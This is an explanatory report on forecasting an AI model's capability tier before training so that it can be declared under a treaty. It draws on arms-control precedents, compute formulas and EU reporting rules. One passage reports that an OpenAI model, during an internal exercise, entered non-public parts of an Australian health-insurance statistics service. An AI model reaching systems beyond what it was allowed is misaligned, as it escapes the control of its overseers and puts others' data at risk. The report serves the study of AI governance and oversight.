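# Predicting an AI Model's Capability Tier Before Training, for Advance Declaration Under a Treaty

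## What would it mean to declare a model's tier before training it?

A treaty that limits dangerous AI models must determine which models the limits cover. One way is to sort models into capability tiers, each defined by what a model can do and each carrying set obligations. Some of those obligations only make sense while the developer is still building the model, so the treaty would also require an advance declaration, which tells the other parties before the training run starts what the developer plans to do and what result it expects. Arms treaties already require notice of some planned activities, such as missile launches. Declaring a tier differs because the developer has to forecast what a model will be able to do before it exists, whereas a state already knows which missile it will launch.

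### How a developer makes a model

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training is the search for good values for the weights. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model receives passages from an enormous collection of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

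The pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful system. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A developer can post-train the same pretrained model many times, with different results, so it is less clear when a model is finished than when a missile is.

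Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that point. Checkpoints let training resume after a hardware failure, and each one is also a working model that someone can test.

Three quantities come up whenever people discuss such a run. The first is compute, the amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of model, pretraining compute is roughly

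C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. (Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more.) Take a developer that plans to train a model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 20,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice running at 40% of that rate, the run will last about 87 days.

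Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct i-th token, and n is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a probability of one in three has a loss of 1.10.

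A capability test is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, testers might set up 100 computer systems with known security flaws and count how many the model breaks into. The score depends partly on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance by giving it good instructions, tools and enough time. If testers do this carelessly, a strong model will get a low score.

### A schedule with three tiers

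No treaty of this kind is in force, so the schedule below is only an illustration.

| Tier | What the model can do | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives an attacker little beyond what a search engine and ordinary software already provide | The developer reports compute and dates |
| 2 | Gives substantial help to a moderately skilled person who attempts a serious cyberattack or tries to make a biological weapon | Notice before training, strong protection of the weights, outside tests before release |
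| 3 | Can carry out such an attack largely on its own, or do most of the work of building its successor | Consent of the other parties before training, inspectors on site, tests of checkpoints |

Consent, on-site inspectors and protection of the weights are required before or during training, when the tier is still a forecast, so an error in the forecast can lead to the wrong precautions. Outside tests before release can wait until there is a model to test. Under-declaration, which means declaring a lower tier than the finished model turns out to have, would leave a tier 3 model on computers that the developer secured for tier 2, with no inspector in the building. Declaring too high a tier would cost the developer money and delay its work, and if every developer did it, inspectors would spend their time on harmless runs.

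### Why ask for notice at all

The first reason to declare a model's tier before training is to give governments and evaluators time to prepare, though it would be simpler to wait and assign the tier by testing the finished model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, pointed out that until recently a government might first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. With earlier notice, governments can prepare cyber defences, police, schools and retraining services. Evaluators who know when training will end can reserve staff for that date.

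Theft is another reason to declare a model's tier before training. Anyone who copies the weight file has the model without paying to train it. An attacker can steal a late checkpoint as easily as the final version, so protection has to begin before release. Belfield adds that early information would help national cyber agencies deter espionage and sabotage against the training data and the computing cluster.

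A model can also do damage before its release, while developers are testing it and using it inside the company. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered this incident.

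Finally, nobody can reliably destroy a model. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching a state cut it up, but watching a developer delete a model file doesn't show whether other copies exist.

Much of this supports giving notice of the *run*, which does not require declaring a tier. An evaluator planning next spring's work needs an end date, and a cyber agency needs to know which cluster to protect. The tier is essential only when duties during training differ by tier.

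### Inputs, measurements and the tier itself

An advance declaration could contain different kinds of statements. A developer could declare its inputs: compute, training data, chips, and start and end dates. The developer in the example above can declare 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 87 days with some confidence, because it planned those numbers and will miss them only if the plan changes or the machines fail. But compute is not harmful in itself, and two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability because one had better data or a better method.

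The developer could go further and declare predicted measurements of the trained model. It might state that the final loss on a specified body of text will be 1.70, give or take 0.02, or that the model will break into between 30 and 50 of the 100 test systems. The developer has to forecast these numbers rather than choose them, typically using smaller models it has already trained. The test score is more closely related to the danger than the loss is, because loss is an average over all sorts of text, and a fall in the average does not show which abilities improved.

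Or the developer could declare the tier itself. It would have to forecast the test scores and then judge what they mean outside the test, such as whether a model that breaks into 45 practice systems would give "substantial help" to a real attacker. The tier also depends on post-training that the developer may not have designed yet. Measurements are closer than inputs to what the parties to a treaty fear, and the tier is closer still, but each is also harder to predict than the last.

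How reliably a forecast identifies a model's tier also depends on how close the predicted score is to a tier boundary. Suppose tier 3 begins at 50 successes out of 100, and the developer's forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the forecast is 35, the model has about one chance in 740 of reaching tier 3. If the forecast is 45, the chance is about one in six, so declaring "tier 2" is much riskier even though the developer is equally skilled at forecasting. If some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, large errors will be more common than the bell curve implies.

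### Belfield's proposal

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed that developers share the capability level they expect a model to reach before they train it. He started from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies voluntarily made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. These included assessing the risks of their models "before and during training" and being open about how they do so. Belfield asked what the companies could usefully share before a training run begins, and with whom.

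Half of the resulting list consists of inputs:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected compute in FLOP
- a description of the pretraining data, for example how much biological sequence data it includes and what the developer has done to prevent tampering
- the location, ownership, main energy source and total computing power of the cluster

The company then gives the model's expected capability level and assesses its risks, including whether it will approach any risk threshold. The company also describes how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training, what physical, personnel and cyber security it has, and which internal and external teams will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

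The list includes inputs and a capability level but no predicted loss or test scores, although those are the forecasts outsiders could most easily check afterwards. Belfield does suggest that governments check whether the declared level is consistent with the declared inputs.

Belfield responds to concerns about the burden on companies by arguing that they already have all this information, since their other commitments should require them to predict capability levels anyway. That is a fair answer about paperwork, but it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. Belfield acknowledges that scaling laws, the formulas that relate inputs to results, "are not an exact science" and that "surprises can happen", which is why the list includes monitoring during training.

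Secrecy is a harder problem for a treaty than it was for Belfield. Dates and compute reveal release plans and costs to competitors, and security details can help an attacker. Belfield's remedy is to publish a limited version and give the rest to trusted actors such as the company's home government. Under a treaty, the verifying party, meaning the state or international body entitled to check the declaration, may be a rival government or answer partly to one. A developer would still give away little by declaring some items, such as how a site gets its power, which satellite images can often show. Declaring the cluster's security arrangements would be riskier.

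### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, have agreed to talk about AI and to report incidents, but they have not agreed to notify each other of training runs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 without formalising it. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November. They also announced what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted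 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

Declaring a model's tier in advance would mean sending a forecast before anything has happened, which is harder than reporting an incident that has already occurred. Even the plans for an incident channel are still vague. In mid-November, EconoTimes noted that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, doubted that the two governments would use such a channel effectively. The journalists also noted the absence of the private sector, which would matter more for declarations because it is the developers who know what they are about to train.

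The channel could still be a first step toward a system for declaring training runs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities but not strategic trust, and that it would benefit from designated contacts and an agreed classification of incidents. A declaration system would also need contacts and classifications.

There was little movement towards one in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking before the leaders met again, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the nearest either government has come to advance notice, but the exchange would cover testing methods rather than plans for particular models,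 and the tests would take place before release rather than before training. EconoTimes observed that China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention such work.

After President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and continued human control of the technology. That account does not mention training runs, or the "minimum guardrails" reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global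 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected worldwide rules. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

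## How have arms treaties handled declarations of things not yet done?

States have exchanged forecasts of their activities for decades, and two treaties show how negotiators dealt with the chance that a forecast would be wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to declare what certain chemical plants expect to do in the coming year. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Its declarations were more like a tier declaration, because a country had to declare the expected result of an experiment it had not yet run.

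### A chemical plant's forecast

Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is both an ink solvent and a starting material for mustard gas. The convention's negotiators could not simply ban such chemicals, so they sorted them into three schedules with different rules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, as the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) explains. Schedule 3 chemicals are often made in large quantities by industry. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, between the two.

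The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare a site if a plant there made, processed or used more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical in any of the previous three years, or expects to do so in the next one. For thiodiglycol the amount is one tonne, so a site that made five tonnes last year must be declared even if it expects to make none next year. The lowest amount in the schedule, one kilogram, applies to BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people. Sites that exceed ten times the declaration amount are open to routine inspection.

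For each chemical, the forecast gives the total amount the site expects to make, process or use, when in the year it will do so, and the purpose, such as sale at home or export to named countries. States send these forecasts to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. Forecasts are due 60 days before the year begins for Schedule 2 and 3 plants, and 90 days before for Schedule 1 facilities. If a plant plans additional activity after its government has filed, the government must declare it at least five days before it starts.

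This late notice matters because forecasting the coming year "may be an extremely difficult task for companies", as the UK government acknowledged in its *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2013). The government asks companies for ten days' warning of additional activities, which leaves officials some time to meet the OPCW's five-day limit.

Suppose a British plant expects to make 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol next year. It must declare that amount, but routine inspections only begin at 10 tonnes. In June a customer places an order that would bring the year's total to 12 tonnes. The company tells the government, which tells the OPCW, and the plant can then fill the order. It has followed the rules even though it will make 50% more than it first declared.

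The British notes require a company to make such a correction for a newly planned chemical, a new purpose, a rise that takes a plant past the inspection level, or "any significant increase" in expected production. They give no percentage for "significant". The listed changes in quantity are all increases, although a catch-all also covers changes in the site's plans. British law makes it an offence to miss the filing date without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not an offence under either provision.

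Inspectors can later compare the declarations with what happened. They give at least 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to an extension, and check production records against the declared levels. They also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals. Inspections are fairly rare. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the UK received five routine inspections in 2025, none of them at a Schedule 2 site, and has received 48 at Schedule 2 sites since 1997.

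Most governments file their forecasts on time. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the deadline for their 2026 forecasts, as did 35 of the 37 states with declarable Schedule 2 or 3 plants. No state was very late, with Belgium filing its Schedule 1 forecast about five weeks after the deadline and Türkiye filing for its Schedule 2 and 3 plants three days late. The year before, 91% of Schedule 1 forecasts and 95% of Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts were on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

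States are less punctual when they report what they have already done, and only 77% of those with something to declare for 2023 met the deadline. But far more states have to report past activity, including many that only trade in the chemicals, and the few that file forecasts tend to have an established chemical industry and officials who know the forms. The difference in punctuality therefore does not mean that forecasting is easier than reporting. These percentages also measure punctuality rather than accuracy, so a government that filed in September with a figure that was wrong by half would count as on time.

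The convention also partly addresses the problem of secrecy. Its annex lists what the OPCW must pass to other states on request, including the name and location of each site, its main activities and the chemicals it handles, but not the predicted amounts.

### Declaring the size of an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974) prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2017). It applied from March 1976, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on how to check it until 1990, when they added a long protocol and brought the treaty into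 force.

Under the protocol, the country exploding the device was the testing party and the other was the verifying party. The verifying party's right to check a test depended on the test's *planned* yield, because that country needed months to drill holes and install equipment beforehand.

- If the planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons, the verifying party could send inspectors to the site to examine the rock and the hole. They could collect samples of the rock, whose properties affect how an explosion shakes the ground.
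- If the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, the verifying party could measure the explosion. It could do this with seismic stations in the testing party's territory, or with sensors in a second hole, usually about 11 metres from the one that held the bomb. The sensors recorded how fast the shock wave travelled through the rock, which is called the hydrodynamic method. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave.

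The testing party only had to say whether the planned yield was above 35 kilotons and whether it was above 50, which placed the test in one of three bands. Declaring a band instead of the expected yield revealed less about the weapon's design and made the forecast easier to get right. A designer who expected 90 kilotons and feared being wrong by 20 could still say "above 50" with confidence.

The two countries then followed a fixed schedule:

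| When | Who | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 June of the year before | Testing party | Give the number of tests it planned above 35 kilotons and above 50 kilotons |
| At least 200 days before the test | Testing party | Give the date, location, yield band, depth, type of rock and layout |
| Within 20 days of that notice | Verifying party | Say which checks it would carry out, if any |
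| At least 120 days before the test | Testing party | Supply the details needed for those checks, such as the properties of the rock and the dimensions of the hole |
| At least 48 hours before the test | Testing party | Give the planned time to the nearest second |

The notice given 200 days ahead had to be correct only "to the extent and degree of accuracy available at that time". After that, the testing party had to report changes in the main items immediately. Once the verifying party had said it would not measure a test, it could change its mind only if the testing party moved the test by more than one minute of latitude or longitude (a minute of latitude is a little under two kilometres) or raised the planned yield from 50 kilotons or less to more than 50.

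Raising the planned yield late could delay a test by months. Suppose the testing party gives notice on 15 March of a 45-kiloton test planned for 1 October, and the verifying party decides not to send inspectors. On 1 July the designers raise the planned yield to 60 kilotons, which gives the verifying party 20 days to reconsider. If it decides on the last of those days, 21 July, to measure the explosion, the test must wait at least another 180 days, until 17 January. The verifying party therefore gets the same 200 days it would have had if the first declaration had been right. Lowering the planned yield did not reopen the choice, so a testing party that was unsure which side of 50 kilotons a device would fall on had a good reason to declare the higher band at the start.

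The protocol limited what a country could gain by declaring every test at 50 kilotons or less to keep the other side's instruments away. If the testing party held fewer than two tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the verifying party could use the hydrodynamic method on two of the largest tests planned that year. From the sixth year the number fell to one. The testing party could not avoid measurement by postponing a chosen test to the next year, because the right to measure it carried over and did not count against that year's allowance.

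These procedures were used only briefly. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, weeks before the treaty entered into force, and the United States began a moratorium in 1992. The protocol is good evidence that two hostile governments could agree on detailed rules for declaring a predicted result, but much weaker evidence of how well such rules would work over many years of difficult cases.

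### Tests that were hard to measure

The hydrodynamic method works best when the bomb sits in a compact container, in a hole of known shape, with dense material packed around it. The protocol called this arrangement a standard configuration and defined it in detail. In a vertical hole, for instance, the container could be no more than 12 metres long and 3 metres wide. Any other arrangement was a non-standard configuration, and the shock wave might reach the sensors in a way that was difficult to convert into a yield.

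For a non-standard test planned above 50 kilotons, the verifying party could demand a reference test, a second explosion also planned above 50 kilotons, with a single container in the standard configuration. It had to take place between 300 and 2,000 metres from the non-standard test, at a similar depth and on the same side of the water table, beforehand or within the following 12 months. The verifying party measured the reference test with sensors in the ground and recorded both explosions on its own distant seismometers. The sensors gave a trustworthy yield for the reference test, and comparing the two seismic records then gave a yield for the non-standard test.

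In a simplified case, the sensors measure the reference test's yield as 100 kilotons, but the estimate from the distant seismometers is 120. Seismic estimates are therefore 20% too high for explosions in this rock. If the seismic estimate for the non-standard test is 150 kilotons, its real yield was probably about 125.

The comparison works because the two explosions occur in the same rock and differ mainly in their layout. Evaluators of AI models can similarly give the same tests to a new model and to one whose abilities they already know from real use. But they would find it harder to find an equivalent for the rules on distance, depth and water, because nobody has established which properties two models must share for their test results to be comparable.

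### Unintended breaches and a disputed correction

Designers could not predict yields exactly, and a country that aimed just below 150 kilotons might go over by accident. The two governments discussed this in the autumn of 1974 and again in the spring of 1976. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The governments did not define "slight". How a similar allowance might work for AI models depends on how large and frequent forecasting errors are.

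The allowance did not prevent a dispute, since before 1990 neither side could measure the other's explosions on the spot. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed. They were looking at much the same earthquake-style recordings as the government, and the argument was about how to convert them into yields. The usual formula is

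m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude of the explosion, Y is its yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from explosions of known yield. American researchers had plenty of those in Nevada. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic wave, and the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The same explosion produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, so the right value of a is higher there.

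Small errors in a cause large errors in the estimated yield. If b is 0.75 and the analyst's value of a is too low by 0.3, the estimate will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal Soviet test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of 250. Everyone in the debate accepted that some correction was necessary but disagreed about its size. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that the estimated yields were consistent with Soviet compliance.

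The two countries had foreseen the problem in 1974, when they agreed to exchange data on past tests so that each could calibrate its seismometers. But the exchange was to take place at ratification, and doubts about verification helped delay ratification. They broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments for the treaty's ratification in 1990.

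### Castle Bravo

The understanding on slight breaches was based on the assumption that forecasts would miss by small amounts. The United States had already made a much larger error with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6,000 kilotons), but it released 15 megatons, the largest yield of any US nuclear test.

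The error came from the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The bomb contained both natural forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. They expected the lithium-7, more than half of the total, to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and left neutrons free to cause further reactions.

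The forecast was wrong because the calculation left out a reaction that mattered, so more careful arithmetic would not have fixed it. Past errors would not have revealed how uncertain the forecast was either, because the first American test of a full-scale hydrogen bomb, in 1952, used liquid deuterium as its fuel and gave the designers no experience with lithium. A developer who introduces a new training technique can be in the same position, with a good record of forecasts for models that were made another way.

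The planners had also based their precautions on the size of explosion they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the United States had announced. Declaring too low a tier under an AI treaty could do the same kind of harm if precautions are matched to the declared tier.

The test ban treaty had some protection against an error of this size, because the right to measure began at a planned yield of 50 kilotons and the limit was 150. A test planned at 49 kilotons that came out 2.5 times as strong as planned, as Castle Bravo did, would have released about 122 kilotons and stayed within the limit. With the same error, a test planned at 100 kilotons would have released 250 and broken the limit, but the verifying party would have had the right to measure it. A test could exceed the limit without triggering the ordinary right of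 measurement only if its yield was more than three times the forecast.

### How far the comparison holds

The chemical convention is a good precedent for declaring a developer's inputs. A company plans its compute and schedule much as a chemical firm plans its output of thiodiglycol, and it can correct the forecast with a short notice if the plan changes. A chemical plant can also measure its output during production, so the manager can stop before it reaches 10 tonnes.

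A model's abilities are harder to control. The developer chooses the data, model size and training method, and nobody can fully calculate what abilities will result. In that respect a training run is more like a nuclear test, where the designer picks the materials and physics determines the yield. But bomb designers had equations for most of what happens in an explosion, and Castle Bravo is notable because those equations failed so badly. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's abilities from its training plan.

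Yield also has the advantage of being a single quantity. The negotiators could put 35, 50 and 150 kilotons on one scale, and any two tests could be ranked by yield. A new AI model may be better than its predecessor at finding security flaws but no better at planning a biology experiment, so it is unclear which model is more capable overall. For the same reason, the safety margin between 50 and 150 kilotons is hard to copy. A treaty could require extra precautions for models that come close to tier 3, but its negotiators would first have to define "a third of the way to tier 3".

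AI capability is also harder to measure than explosive yield. An explosion has one true yield, whoever measures it, and by 1990 the two countries had agreed on which instruments to use and where to drill the holes, though they had spent much of the previous decade arguing over one constant in a formula. AI evaluators have no agreed instrument. Two competent teams can choose different tasks and get different results for the same model, and a developer that wants a low score can put less effort into elicitation.

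AI is easier to verify than nuclear testing in one respect, because evaluators can test a model more than once. They can test checkpoints during training and retest the finished model later with better methods. Inspectors can't examine a nuclear explosion partway through, and if their sensors fail, they can't repeat the measurement.

That difference matters because both treaties require a correction when someone decides to change the plan and therefore knows the old declaration is out of date. A chemical firm sends a new notice when it plans additional production, and a testing party sent one when it raised the planned yield. At Castle Bravo the plan never changed. The designers still expected 6 megatons at detonation, so a duty to report changes would have produced no report. Similarly, a training run's compute, data and dates can all match the declaration while the model turns out a tier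 higher than anyone expected. The developer would have nothing to report until someone tested a checkpoint.

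## What must developers already report before and during training?

Some AI developers already have to tell governments about their training plans, much as chemical plants must forecast their production. They mostly report their compute, their security and how they manage risk. None of the laws below requires a developer to declare the capability tier it expects from a particular training run, though European rules provide for related forecasts in two places.

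### Notice based on compute

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

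Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as worded in July 2026, a developer must still notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers usually learn this early, because they have to reserve chips long before training starts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run begins.

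A developer has to estimate its training compute beforehand, and its two weeks to notify the Commission start with that estimate. The developer in the first section's example plans to use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 87 days, so it would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold about 14 days into the run. If the two weeks started only then, the Commission might hear nothing for the first four weeks. Under the current rule, a developer that finished its estimate the day before training could still notify almost two weeks into the run, although the Act also demands notice "without delay".

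The notice gives the expected compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold sends nothing, but it must track compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total will pass 10²⁵. A developer that fails to notify can face a fine. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Three weeks later its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

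A treaty could borrow only part of this approach, because the AI Act regulates products. According to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission expects early notice from developers that intend to sell a model in the EU, but a laboratory that trained one purely for research might have nothing to report.

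The United States briefly had a broader reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed companies to tell the federal government about ongoing and planned training of powerful models, their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order defined these models by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024, the department proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months of planned training. It never completed that rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

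California and New York also use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but require most of their reports later, when a model is ready for use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely.

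*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments appear repeatedly in American state bills and international rules. Because the thresholds differ, the developer in the example would have to notify the European Commission but would fall outside both state laws, unless post-training added another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What counts towards the total

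A compute threshold only works if developers count the same things. The Commission accepts two methods. A developer can use the first section's formula, based on the size of the model and the amount of data, or it can start from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

For the example developer, both methods give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifying party could compare the two results, since one depends on the model's design and the other on the chips and the electricity they use.

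The European Commission allows an error of 30% either way, because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore make an acceptable estimate and still end up at almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, so developers with estimates below the threshold have to keep monitoring their usage.

Developers must include in the total the compute used for pretraining, post-training and generating private synthetic data, including any samples they discard. They can leave out evaluations and failed experiments. When they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, they can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability while its own total stays below the threshold.

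All these figures come from the developers. In November 2026, several European civil society groups complained in an open letter that the EU's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Where developers already forecast capability

A developer above the EU threshold can argue that its model will not match the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the stricter duties. To support the argument, it should send the Commission the results it has or expects, including "forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". Of these laws, this provision comes closest to requiring an advance declaration of capability. A developer that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially.

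But only a developer that wants lighter duties has a reason to file such a forecast, so the procedure encourages low predictions. The Commission limits this incentive by placing the burden of proof on the developer and keeping the stricter duties in force while it decides. It also doesn't accept planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so the developer's argument has to be about what the model can do.

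A model's class depends on a comparison with "the most advanced models", a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A developer that wants to predict its model's class therefore has to forecast its competitors' progress as well as its own. A treaty with fixed tiers would avoid this difficulty.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory for a different forecast, an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Each signatory must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the protections it would need at each tier.

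A company whose models have reached its second tier for cyberattacks might, for example, estimate a 10% chance of having a third-tier model by March 2027 and a 50% chance by September. Under the code, companies may give probabilities or ranges of dates and should state their assumptions. They may also draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers.

Such an estimate gives a regulator useful warning, but it is about when a company will reach a tier, whereas a treaty declaration would be about a single training run. A company planning three large runs before September would not have to identify which was most likely to reach the third tier. Each company also defines its own tiers, so one company's third tier may correspond to another's second.

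The AI Office may receive the estimate after training has begun. The company has up to four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm the framework containing the estimate, and five more business days to send that framework to the AI Office. If the example developer notified the Commission on the first day of its 12-week run and used all the time allowed, the AI Office would receive the estimate about five weeks into the run. A company with an existing framework would already have an estimate on file.

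The code allows for some forecasts being wrong. Regulators are to treat information about future plans as "subject to change", much as the chemical convention allows a plant to revise an honest forecast. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin that takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company with a record of underestimating its models should therefore leave more room below the next tier.

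The company must also send the AI Office a second document, the Model Report, by the time a model goes on sale. In it, the company explains its risk assessment and describes in general terms how it will develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capability. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. The report gives a regulator some information about the next model, but in broad terms and on a schedule set by the sale of the current one.

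### Testing at set points during training

Besides forecasts, the code requires companies to test a model during development. The company chooses trigger points at which it will run quick, often automated, evaluations, and justifies its choice. It can base them on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, such as how many people have access. The code does not set a common interval, such as every doubling of compute. If a quick test gives a worrying result, the company should assess the model more thoroughly.

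The leading companies once set such intervals for themselves, using "effective compute", the number of operations adjusted for improvements in method. A new technique that achieves the same result with half the operations doubles the effective compute of a run. Anthropic promised in 2023 to test its models after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

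These multiples lead to different testing schedules. Suppose the example developer's previous model used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the new run, and its methods have not changed. The new model would reach twice its predecessor's compute on day 17, four times on day 35, six times on day 52 and eight times on day 70. OpenAI's rule would have required tests on days 17, 35 and 70, Anthropic's on day 35, and Google DeepMind's on day 52.

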